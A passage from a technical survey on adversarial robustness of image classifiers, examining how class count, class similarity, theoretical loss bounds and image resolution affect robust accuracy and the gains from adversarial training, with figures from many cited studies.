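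The results for cats show that attacks cause some misclassifications more often than others. Of 1,000 CIFAR-10 cat images under attack, a TRADES network still classified 262 correctly. It misclassified 254 as dogs, 387 as one of the other four animals and 97 as vehicles. Four of the nine incorrect classes are vehicles, so about 328 images would have been misclassified as vehicles if the errors had been spread evenly across those classes.

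Classes also differ greatly in robustness. Tian and colleagues tried 20 combinations of training method and attack on CIFAR-10, and in all of them automobiles were the most robust class and cats the least. With plain adversarial training and a PGD attack, robust accuracy was 71.6% for automobiles and 25.3% for cats. Newer methods have not changed this pattern much. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) lists cat and deer as the most vulnerable classes, and *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) finds that cat, deer, dog and frog are the harder classes for students distilled with RSLAD.

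In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether cats are hard to recognise regardless of the other classes. They used TRADES to train two five-class networks on the same cat images. Cat was the least robust class when the other classes were all animals, and the most robust when they were all non-animals. Both networks had the same number of classes, so that number can't explain the reversal.

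Their theoretical model suggests why similarity between classes matters so much. In the model, a linear classifier separates two bell-shaped clouds of points, one per class. The harder class's robust error has the same formula as its clean error, except that the perturbation budget is subtracted from half the distance between the clouds. A fixed budget therefore removes a larger fraction of that distance when the clouds are close together. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that a class's robust accuracy rose with its average distance from the other classes in the trained network's representation, but had no clear relation to the variance within the class.

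Tian and colleagues also removed all the dogs from the CIFAR-10 training set and retrained the network. Of the 200 cat images that the attack had previously made the network classify as dogs, 119 became robust. This experiment with adversarial training only reduced the number of classes from ten to nine, but it supports the third premise for at least one rival class. Removing trucks instead would presumably have made far fewer cat images robust.

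CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 groups of five, such as kinds of tree, so only 4 of the 99 wrong classes for an image are in its own group. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) reports that 39% of an adversarially trained network's errors under attack stayed within the right group, but the accuracies in another of the paper's tables imply about 21%. On average, a wrong class inside the group receives about 15 times as many errors as one outside it if the 39% figure is right, and about 6 times as many if the 21% figure is right. Most errors still fall outside the group because it contains so few of the wrong classes.

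Counting errors in this way also misses some of the classes an image could be mistaken for, because it records only one wrong answer per image. Ma and colleagues therefore attacked 1,000 test images again, aiming in turn at each of the 95 classes outside the image's group. Only 24.6% of the images survived, barely more than the 21.4% that survived an ordinary attack that could use any of the 99 wrong classes. The comparison is rough because 95 targeted attempts make a stronger attack than a single untargeted one. But it suggests that a vulnerable image can usually be pushed into a dissimilar class as well as a similar one. If so, many of the images that could be pushed into a newly added class were already vulnerable, which would explain why robust accuracy falls so much more slowly than in the independent case.

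### The lowest loss any classifier could achieve

Some robust error may be unavoidable. If an attacker can turn an image of a cat and an image of a dog into the same image, no classifier can classify both correctly. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) worked out the lowest robust error that such overlap permits.

Their method starts by drawing a neighbourhood around each training image, containing every altered version within the budget. It then builds a *conflict hypergraph*. Each image is a node, and a hyperedge joins any set of images from different classes whose neighbourhoods share a point. (An ordinary edge joins two nodes, while a hyperedge can join more.)

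Suppose three equally common images $u$, $v$ and $w$ each belong to a different class. Let $q_u$ be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to $u$'s correct class anywhere in $u$'s neighbourhood, and define $q_v$ and $q_w$ in the same way. If the neighbourhoods of $u$ and $v$ share a point, then $q_u+q_v$ can't exceed 1, because the probabilities of all classes at that point add up to 1.

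Suppose first that every pair of neighbourhoods overlaps but that no point belongs to all three. The constraints are

$$q_u+q_v\le 1,\qquad q_u+q_w\le 1,\qquad q_v+q_w\le 1.$$

Adding them gives $q_u+q_v+q_w\le 3/2$, so the classifier can be right at most half the time on average. It reaches that limit by splitting its answer evenly between the two possible classes in each overlap. Now suppose that all three neighbourhoods share a point. Then $q_u+q_v+q_w\le 1$, and the best average is one third. The lowest possible loss is 1/2 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. (The paper labels its general formulas for the two cases as losses, but they give the share of correct answers.)

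For a whole dataset, with $p_v$ the frequency of image $v$, the lowest loss $L^*$ comes from a linear program:

$$1-L^*=\max_{q\ge 0}\ \sum_v p_v q_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{v\in e} q_v\le 1\ \text{ for every hyperedge } e.$$

The three-image example extends to any larger number of classes. If the neighbourhoods of $C$ images from $C$ classes overlap only in pairs, the best average stays at 1/2 however large $C$ is, but it falls to $1/C$ if they all share one point. Among images that already conflict with one another, extra classes therefore lower the best average only when many neighbourhoods meet at the same point.

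Overlaps among three or more images matter very little in practice. The full program is too large to solve for CIFAR-10, so Dai and colleagues solved smaller versions that kept only hyperedges joining at most two, three or four images. Leaving out constraints cannot raise the computed loss, so the result is still a valid lower bound. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, they found about 3 million three-image overlaps and 10 million four-image overlaps in CIFAR-10, but including them did not change the bound. Overlaps among more than two images made no difference on CIFAR-100 either.

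*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion for MNIST and CIFAR-10 using optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extended the bounds to the cross-entropy loss. In its test on 200 MNIST images of four digits, ignoring the larger overlaps again had little effect at small budgets.

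The bound is zero at the usual budgets. Dai and colleagues report an optimal loss of 0 on CIFAR-10 even at an ℓ2 budget of 2, four times the standard one. The ℓ∞ distance of 0.27 that Risse and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet supports this, since two neighbourhoods of radius 8/255 can meet only if the images are within 0.063 of each other. The positions of the training images therefore do not limit robust accuracy on these datasets, whether they have 10 classes or 200.

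Trained networks fall far short of the bound. Dai and colleagues used TRADES to train a large WideResNet on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, bird and ship), with 1,000 images of each. Its robust error was about 60% at a perturbation budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero. Always predicting "bird" would have given an error of 67%. The error was measured on the training images, so poor generalisation does not explain it.

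The gap was much larger than earlier studies had found with two classes, and Dai and colleagues conclude that robust training has more difficulty fitting data with more classes. That may be right, but the evidence comes from comparing separate studies. Their tests of larger networks also began at an ℓ2 budget of 1, twice the usual value, and larger networks helped only at that budget. A bound of zero on training images does not guarantee anything about new images, since a classifier could reach it by memorising the training set.

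The calculation also shows that closeness in pixels differs from the similarity that networks respond to. The CIFAR-10 pairs with the most unavoidable conflict at large budgets were bird and deer, bird and frog, and deer and frog. Cat and dog, the pair that stands out in Tian and colleagues' results, was not among them.

### Experiments that vary the number of classes

The most direct test is to train networks on different numbers of classes from the same dataset. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) did this on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, starting with the first few classes and adding the others in label order. They used standard training, with no adversarial examples, then attacked the networks with FGSM, FGSM with a random start, PGD, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which solves an optimisation problem to find a small change that causes a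 misclassification. They measured robustness only on images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Robustness fell as the number of classes rose on all three datasets, though the results were visibly noisy.

The amount of training data grew along with the number of classes, which could have caused part of the fall in robustness. In another experiment in the same paper, adding data with the number of classes fixed lowered robustness at first and raised it only later.

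Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* by training two series of networks on 2 to 10 MNIST digits, again with standard training. The first series used all the available images, so each digit kept about 6,000 images while the total grew. The second held the total at 10,000, so the number per digit fell from 5,000 to 1,000. Robustness declined in both series as the number of digits increased, so neither the total amount of data nor the amount per class can explain the whole decline.

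However, Li and colleagues used only FGSM, a weak attack, because a stronger one might have hidden the differences between the networks. At the usual budget, a strong attack reduces a CIFAR-10 network with standard training to 0% robust accuracy, so having more classes can't lower it any further. These experiments show how quickly undefended networks fail under mild attacks, and this pattern may not carry over to adversarially trained networks.

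Adding classes in label order causes another problem, because the later networks had to distinguish classes that were more similar as well as more numerous. The first two classes in CIFAR-10 are airplane and automobile, and the next six are all animals. In MNIST, Dai and colleagues found the most conflict between 4 and 9 and between 7 and 9, and neither pair is present until 9 is added as the last class. Repeating the experiment with random sets of classes would separate the effect of the number of classes from that of their similarity.

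Li and colleagues' own results show how much similarity between images could affect robustness. They built three datasets, each with 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class. In the first, the classes were bands of brightness; in the second, ordinary ImageNet categories; and in the third, photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures. Robustness under FGSM was highest for the bands, where images of different classes are far apart compared with images of the same class, and lowest for the styles, where the opposite is true.

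Training with more classes can even improve robustness. *Feature Averaging* (2024) compared networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 with all ten labels to networks trained on the same images sorted into two classes. Under a PGD attack on the two-class task, the networks trained with ten labels were more robust. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes similar claims, including a theoretical one that an attacker needs a number of perturbations proportional to the number of classes.

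These results are compatible with the rival-class argument, which concerns how many wrong answers an attacker can aim for. *Feature Averaging* varied only the detail of the training labels, and every network had the same two possible answers at test time. Finer labels may teach a network more useful features, while extra rival classes may still make its final task harder. Moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 changes both the detail of the labels and the number of rival classes.

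More recently, *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) tested a detector of adversarial examples on subsets of CIFAR-100 with 20 to 100 classes. The detector found more than 98% of the adversarial examples whatever the number of classes. This has little bearing on the rival-class argument, because a detector only has to detect an attack, not recover the correct class.

### Lower robustness and larger gains

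Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 experiment measured the gain from a defence, since both used standard training throughout. Even if extra classes always lowered robust accuracy, the gain could go either way. The toy case shows this if we imagine a new method that halves each rival's reach, from 1% of images to 0.5%:

| Classes | Baseline robust accuracy | New method | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
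| 10 | 91.4% | 95.6% | 4.2 |
| 100 | 37.0% | 60.9% | 23.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 0.7 |

The method improves the network by the same amount against each incorrect class, however many classes there are. But as the number of classes grows, the overall gain rises almost sixfold and then nearly disappears. With few classes, the original network has few errors to correct, and with very many, the improved network still mistakes inputs for one of the remaining incorrect classes.

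The number of classes alone can't explain Lee and Chung's results either, because the advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training shrinks as the number of classes increases, while SAAD's advantage over TRADES grows.

Gains also vary between classes within a dataset. In Tian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, replacing plain adversarial training with TRADES raised robust accuracy under PGD by 4.2 points overall. Accuracy rose by 9.0 points for automobiles and 4.1 for cats, but fell by 1.3 for birds. With 1,000 test images per class, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the gap between automobiles and birds is too large to be explained that way.

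Some of these gains reduce the robustness of a similar class. When Tian and colleagues cut the TRADES penalty for dogs from 6 to 0.5 and left the other classes unchanged, the robust accuracy of cats rose from 26.2% to 33.6%, while that of dogs fell from 43.0% to 34.1%. A dataset with many similar classes has more pairs in which one class can gain robustness as the other loses it, and an average over all classes hides these shifts.

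### Using CIFAR-100's coarse labels as a control

Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 can't isolate the effect of class count, because CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* attributes CIFAR-100's greater difficulty to its sparser classes. STL-10 has 10 classes, like CIFAR-10, and 500 training images per class, like CIFAR-100, but its images are larger and it has only 5,000 training images in total.

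CIFAR-100's 20 groups offer a better comparison because they allow researchers to change the labels without changing the images. A full experiment would need five training sets:

| Training set | Labels | Images | Images per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. All images, fine labels | 100 | 50,000 | 500 |
| B. All images, group labels | 20 | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| C. A fifth of the images, group labels | 20 | 10,000 | 500 |
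| D. One fine class from each group | 20 | 10,000 | 500 |
| E. All five fine classes from four groups | 20 | 10,000 | 500 |

A and B have the same images but different labels. Comparing B with C shows the effect of more data with the same labels. D and E have the same number of classes and images, but the classes in E are much more alike. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) adversarially trained networks on a set built like E, but to study how the networks group similar classes. To measure gains, one would train networks with both the baseline and the new method on each set. The design is imperfect because a group label covers five different kinds of object and may be harder to learn than a fine label.

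Robustness on the 20 group labels has to be measured with an attack that targets classes outside the correct group, because an ordinary attack often just swaps one class for another in the same group. Ma and colleagues' adversarially trained network chose the right group for 37.8% of images under an ordinary attack, but for only 24.6%, the figure reported above, when the attack targeted other groups.

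The paper also contains something close to a comparison of A and B. Besides the single network trained on 100 labels, it tests a system in which one network assigns images to the 20 groups and 20 smaller specialists then classify within them. Every part was adversarially trained. Under the attack aimed outside the group, the system scored 25.8% and the single network 24.6%. With TRADES, the system scored 29.2% and the single network 30.0%. Both differences are small given that each figure, based on 1,000 test images, has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The single network was also deeper than any part of the system, which could hide a benefit from the coarser labels. The comparison gives no sign that training on a fifth as many labels makes a network better at defending the same 20 groups.

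## Image resolution and adversarial robustness

Image size and the number of classes both increase from MNIST to ImageNet, so either could explain the differences between datasets. An attacker can change 49 times as many pixel values in a 224 × 224 image as in a CIFAR image. When researchers shrink the same pictures to several sizes, networks trained on the larger versions usually withstand less change per pixel. They often withstand a larger total change, though, and adversarial training does not help consistently more at any one resolution.

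### Per-pixel and total distortion

Imagine doubling the width and height of a picture by replacing each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of copies, and doing the same to an adversarial perturbation. The attacked picture looks as it did before. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays the same, and so does its mean squared distortion (MSE), the average squared change over all pixel values. But the ℓ2 length doubles, because four times as many values now change. For an image with $n$ pixel values,

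$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{n\cdot\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

A colour image $s$ pixels wide and high has $3s^2$ values, so for a fixed change per pixel, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation grows in proportion to $s$. CIFAR-10's usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would have to become 3.5 at 224 × 224 to allow the same change per pixel, and a budget of 0.5 would allow a seventh as much. Whether large images are easier to attack can therefore depend on whether one compares ℓ2 length or change per pixel.

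### Why sensitivity might grow with image size

Even an untrained network becomes more sensitive as its input grows, according to Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Take a single neuron connected to $d$ pixel values. Training usually starts from random weights with a variance of $1/d$, which keeps the neuron's output at about the same size however many inputs it has. A typical weight is then about $1/\sqrt d$. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $\epsilon$, following the signs of the weights, can therefore change the output by

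$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|\;\approx\;\epsilon\cdot d\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\;=\;\epsilon\sqrt d.$$

Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 multiplies $d$ by 49 and the effect of the attack by 7.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend this to deep networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. They prove, under several assumptions, that the change per pixel a network can withstand is inversely proportional to the image's width, while the total ℓ2 length of the change it can withstand stays the same. The proof assumes that each unit blocks half its inputs regardless of the weights, and that the weights average zero, have a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs, and are independent between layers and uncorrelated within a neuron. These assumptions roughly hold before training but not after. The theorem also does not cover the shortcut connections of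 ResNets.

To see what survives training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels across by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks on each size. With ordinary training, sensitivity still grew with $\sqrt d$. Adversarial training with PGD weakened the dependence on size and, when strong enough, almost removed it, though clean accuracy had started to suffer by then. The adversarially trained networks offered about the same trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability at every size. The gain from adversarial training therefore grew with image size in this experiment, because only the ordinary baseline got worse. (The test attack was tiny, at about 0.2/255.)

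Enlarging images by copying pixels adds no information, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also shrank larger images. They used about 80,000 ImageNet images at 256 × 256, with similar classes merged into 12. Networks trained normally again became more vulnerable as image size increased. But adversarial training achieved much better trade-offs between accuracy and robustness on the full-size images than on the reduced ones, so the extra detail helped the defence.

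On the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, however, their networks were more sensitive on test images than on training images, and this gap grew with $\sqrt d$. Robustness learned on the training set may therefore carry over less well to test images at high resolution.

### Concentration of measure

Another argument blames the data instead of the network. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) treat images as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value, each running from 0 to 1. They make two main assumptions:

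1. The images of class $c$ are spread out, so that their probability density never exceeds some number $U_c$. (A class spread evenly over the whole cube has $U_c=1$.)
2. The classifier gives every point in the cube a label, and gives the label $c$ to at most half of the cube.

A random image from class $c$ is then either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance $\epsilon$ of an adversarial example, with probability at least

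$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

(The published theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected this to $\pi$ from the proof.)

The proof uses concentration of measure, the fact that in a cube with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set that fills at least half the cube. The points with other labels form such a set. The fraction in the formula is an upper bound on the volume of the points further than $\epsilon$ from that set, and multiplying it by $U_c$ gives an upper bound on the share of class $c$ that lies that far away.

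If $U_c=1$ and $\epsilon=1$, at least 99.3% of images are misclassified or vulnerable. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, but it matters because an ℓ2 length of 1 amounts to a typical change of 4.6/255 per value in a CIFAR image and only 0.66/255 in a 224 × 224 image.

The same formula holds for ℓ∞ attacks, but its guarantee is far weaker. At the usual budget of 8/255, the subtracted term is about 5 even with $U_c=1$, so the guaranteed probability is negative and the theorem rules nothing out. *It Is All About Data* surveys related proofs, which start from the images an imperfect classifier already gets wrong and show that most other images lie near them.

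Real image classes are far too concentrated for the theorem in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) to rule out a robust classifier. Under the theorem, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a very small volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues looked for this concentration in three image collections. They enclosed each class in a box aligned with the directions in which its images vary, and wrote the volume of the box as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. From 32 × 32 to 96 × 96, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for photographs of seeds and from 0.82 to 2.27 for photographs of food.

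A class confined to such a box has a density of at least $e^{\lambda n}$ somewhere. Putting this into Shafahi and colleagues' formula, with $\gamma$ for the mean squared distortion, gives

$$1-\frac{e^{-n(\pi\gamma-\lambda)}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}.$$

With this many pixels, the result is positive only if $\pi\gamma$ is larger than $\lambda$. Even for $\lambda=0.80$, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.25, which corresponds to a typical change of half the range from black to white. Real attacks usually succeed with a $\gamma$ of 0.0001 or less, so the theorem, though correct, is uninformative for these images.

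The volume estimates are rough. Each class had to have more images than pixel values, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues produced at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing the originals, and new photographs could easily fall outside the boxes. But the estimate of $\lambda$ would have to be thousands of times too large for the bound to be useful. Small volumes alone do not make a robust classifier possible, since the classes must also be far enough apart.

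Shafahi and colleagues did not think dimension was the main problem either. They proved that enlarging MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a $b\times b$ block leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged, provided the ℓ2 budget also grows by a factor of $b$. Averaging each block recovers the original digit and shrinks the perturbation's ℓ2 length by at least a factor of $b$, so any classifier for small digits is at least as robust on large ones after this averaging.

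Their adversarially trained networks behaved in nearly this way, with each doubling of the digits' width doubling the ℓ2 length of the perturbations the networks withstood. Shafahi and colleagues then compared MNIST enlarged to 56 × 56 with CIFAR-10. Both have 10 classes and just over 3,000 pixel values per image, but CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They concluded that the complexity of the images, more than their dimension, explains why adversarial training works better on some datasets than others.

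### The same pictures at four resolutions

Comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 changes the pictures while holding the dimension fixed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead varied the dimension by shrinking the same large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels across. They used VegSeed (4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (15,000 photographs of 30 dishes) and ResynthDB (17,411 AI-generated images, classified by which of 10 generators made them). They trained 192 networks in total, using four architectures on each dataset at each resolution and training each architecture in four ways: with no defence, JPEG compression of the input, denoising of the input, or adversarial training.

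They then searched for the smallest distortion that fooled each network on each image it had classified correctly, and recorded the mean squared distortion that was enough to fool it on 90% of those images. On Food-30, a ResNet-50 with adversarial training was the most robust network at every resolution. The distortion needed to fool it at that rate fell more than fivefold, from 0.000315 at 64 pixels to 0.0000566 at 400.

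The total ℓ2 length rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 over the same range. The table converts the results for the most robust network on each dataset into the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value and the total length.

| Distortion needed for 90% attack success | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, typical change per value | 4.5/255 | 3.1/255 | 2.4/255 | 1.9/255 |
| Food-30, total ℓ2 length | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.21 |
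| VegSeed, typical change per value | 6.6/255 | 2.6/255 | 2.2/255 | 1.7/255 |
| VegSeed, total ℓ2 length | 2.86 | 2.22 | 3.80 | 4.55 |
| ResynthDB, typical change per value | 2.2/255 | 1.6/255 | 0.6/255 | 0.5/255 |
| ResynthDB, total ℓ2 length | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

The image width grows by a factor of 6.25 from the first column to the last. If the argument about untrained networks still held after training, the change per value would fall by that factor and the total length would stay constant. If the networks used copied pixels optimally, as in the MNIST theorem, the change per value would stay constant and the total length would grow by a factor of 6.25. On Food-30, the change per value falls by a factor of 2.4, which is about halfway between the two predictions on a logarithmic scale. On ResynthDB, it falls by a factor of 4.7, which is closer to the first prediction.

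The change per pixel better indicates what a network could have achieved. A classifier for 400-pixel photographs could begin by averaging them down to 64 pixels, which would not increase the typical change per value. It should then withstand roughly the same change per pixel as the 64-pixel network, which corresponds to a total length of about 12.3 at the larger size. The ResNet-50 trained on 400-pixel images withstood 5.2. The loss of robustness per pixel therefore looks like a weakness of the trained network rather than a limit imposed by the larger images.

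Averaging pixels to make images smaller would reduce clean accuracy, because networks trained on small images were generally less accurate on clean images. When the perturbation budget is very small, a high-resolution network can have higher robust accuracy than a low-resolution one because it classifies more clean images correctly.

On ResynthDB, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 became more fragile at higher resolution by both measures. The total ℓ2 length of the perturbation it withstood fell from 0.80 at 64 pixels to 0.32 at 400. Telling image generators apart may depend on faint traces that an attacker can easily erase or imitate.

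One of the four architectures complicates the explanation based on input size. It resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before passing it to CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, so CLIP's input size never changes. Yet on Food-30, with no defence, the mean squared distortion needed to fool CLIP fell by a factor of 6.5 as image resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels. Input size cannot have caused this drop, but the finer detail in the pictures or the resizing itself might have.

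Resolution also affects how much harder it is to force a particular wrong class than to cause any error. On Food-30 at 64 pixels, forcing a particular wrong class took a perturbation with 1.9 times the ℓ2 length of one that could produce any wrong class. At 400 pixels, the ratio was 1.6. It also fell as resolution increased on VegSeed, but showed no steady trend on ResynthDB. If dissimilar classes are easier to reach at high resolution, the effects of class count and image size may not be independent.

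### The gain from adversarial training at each resolution

The same experiments show whether adversarial training helps more at some resolutions than at others. The next table lists the ratio of the distortion that fools an adversarially trained network to the distortion that fools the same architecture without a defence. Both distortions are measured at the same resolution, so the ratio is the same whether we use ℓ2 length or typical change per pixel.

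| Factor by which adversarial training raised the distortion needed | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, MobileNet | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Food-30, EfficientNet | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Food-30, CLIP | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| ResynthDB, MobileNet | 3.1 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| ResynthDB, EfficientNet | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
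| ResynthDB, CLIP | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Between 64 and 400 pixels, the factor rises for three of the four networks on Food-30 and falls for three of the four on ResynthDB. It barely changes for the remaining network on each dataset. Each figure compares just two networks, so the smaller differences may be noise, but even the large ones go in both directions. Architecture matters more than resolution. On Food-30, ResNet-50 gains at least three times as much as CLIP at every size.

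Whether the absolute gain from adversarial training rises or falls with resolution again depends on the unit. Adversarial training raised the typical change per value that the Food-30 ResNet-50 withstood by 3.6/255 at 64 pixels and by only 1.6/255 at 400. In ℓ2 length, the same gains are 1.6 at 64 pixels and 4.3 at 400.

The training attack was unusual too, which limits the comparison with standard adversarial training. Normally the attack raises the loss as far as possible within a fixed perturbation budget. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set the budget so high that it had no effect, took up to 200 small steps, and stopped as soon as the network made a mistake. The training images therefore changed only about as much as needed to fool the network at that point in training, which was probably less per pixel at high resolution.

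The limit on steps may have had the same effect. If each step had an ℓ2 length of 0.01, as is usual with this attack, 200 steps could move an image by at most 2.0. That is 4.6/255 per value at 64 pixels but 0.7/255 at 400. Weaker training attacks may therefore explain part of the decline among the adversarially trained networks, but not all of it, because the undefended networks declined as well.

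### Pixels without information

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) argue in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that larger images mostly do not contain enough extra useful detail to offset the vulnerability added by their extra pixels. The ambient dimension of an image is its number of pixel values. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is, loosely, the number of independent ways in which neighbouring images differ. CIFAR-10 has an ambient dimension of 3,072 and an estimated intrinsic dimension between 9 and 32, depending on the method.

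Clean training images constrain a network's behaviour only along the directions in which real images vary. In all other directions its behaviour is a by-product of training, which an attacker can exploit. Haldar and colleagues studied two-layer networks trained on clean data from a simplified cluster model. They proved that the ℓ∞ budget needed to fool such a network goes to zero as the gap grows between the input dimension and the number of dimensions along which the data vary. Their upper bound on the perturbation's ℓ2 length levels off instead, much as in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' analysis.

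Haldar and colleagues tested the effect of image size by adding plain grey borders to MNIST digits. The borders carry no information, yet networks trained on the wider images were easier to fool. They also trained ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels. From 64 to 320 pixels, the ambient dimension grew 25-fold, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. At a given ℓ∞ budget, the networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable.

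All these networks had ordinary training. Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training closes the gap because the attacked images spread out in every direction around the real ones, but that covering so many directions takes far more data. They did not test this. The experiments with enlarged CIFAR-10 images fit the claim that adversarial training closes the gap, since it almost removed the effect of copied pixels.

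Shrinking images too much can reduce robustness. In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pan and Zufelt (2020) trained networks on images at half, full and double size (for ImageNet, a quarter, half and full size). Without a defence, networks trained on the smallest MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images were almost always the most robust. On CIFAR-100, the original 32 × 32 images gave the most robust network. At 16 × 16 the network probably lost details needed to separate 100 classes, and at 64 × 64 the attacker had more pixels to alter. The undefended ImageNet networks had at most 3.1% robust accuracy at any size, which is too low for a useful comparison between sizes.

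When the defence was JPEG compression or a similar smoothing method, larger images usually did better at small perturbation budgets, but their advantage often shrank or reversed at 16/255. These results are weak evidence about robustness because, as Shafahi and colleagues mention, attackers had already broken this kind of defence by 2018. Pan and Zufelt did not test adversarial training.

Pan and Zufelt found a clearer effect of contrast. Networks trained on images with more contrast were usually more robust, and at 16/255 an MNIST network trained at half contrast scored as much as 33 points below the others under FGSM. They suggest that strong contrast makes features easier to recognise. A simpler explanation is that halving the contrast roughly halves the differences between images while the attacker's budget stays the same. An attack of 16/255 on the faded digits is about as strong as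 one of 32/255 on the originals. The same budget can therefore allow a stronger attack on one dataset than on another, even if their images have the same resolution.

### Training and test resolution on ImageNet

ImageNet models resize each picture before classifying it, so researchers can change the resolution at test time without retraining. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, did this with eight networks adversarially trained at 224 × 224. All eight had their highest robust accuracy at 256 or 288 pixels, between 0.2 and 2.2 points above their result at 224, even though more pixels should favour the attacker when the perturbation budget is fixed at 4/255.

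The improvement depends on the budget. For their most robust architecture, a modified ConvNeXt-B (a modern convolutional network), these were the results:

| Budget | 192 | 224 (training size) | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

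At 4/255, raising the resolution from 224 to 256 pixels improves robust accuracy about as much as clean accuracy, so most of the robust gain may come from better recognition. At 8/255, the stronger attack outweighs that benefit at 288 pixels and above. For ℓ2 attacks, Singh and colleagues increased the budget in proportion to image width, which keeps the change per pixel constant, and found almost no improvement.

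They also trained the same architecture further on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 8/255, then fine-tuned it on smaller datasets at the same budget. These results can be compared across datasets more directly than leaderboard results, which come from different budgets and architectures.

| Dataset | Classes | Resolution | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 224 × 224 | 71.7% | 33.2% |
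| Flowers-102 | 102 | 224 × 224 | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32 | 74.8% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 93.6% | 58.2% |

ImageNet's 17-point lead over CIFAR-100 on the leaderboard disappears when both are attacked with the same perturbation budget per pixel. Flowers-102 has two more classes than CIFAR-100 and images seven times as wide, but its robust accuracy is about 20 points higher. Flowers may be easier to tell apart, and the network was pretrained on photographs of that size, whereas Singh and colleagues had to alter its early layers for the CIFAR images. Even so, higher resolution did not prevent higher robust accuracy in this comparison.

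## Dataset difficulty and the data that robust learning needs

Flowers-102 and CIFAR-100 have almost the same number of classes, yet in Singh and colleagues' experiments robust accuracy was about 20 points higher on Flowers-102 at the same budget. Datasets can be difficult in different ways, and a remedy for one kind of difficulty may do nothing for another. For instance, adding a million images from a generator trained only on the dataset itself raises robust accuracy by about nine points on CIFAR-10 but by less than two on Tiny-ImageNet.

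### Four kinds of difficulty

| Difficulty | Meaning | Would more training images help? |
|---|---|---|
| Label overlap | The same image could belong to more than one class | No |
| Small class distance | Images of different classes lie within twice the perturbation budget of each other | No |
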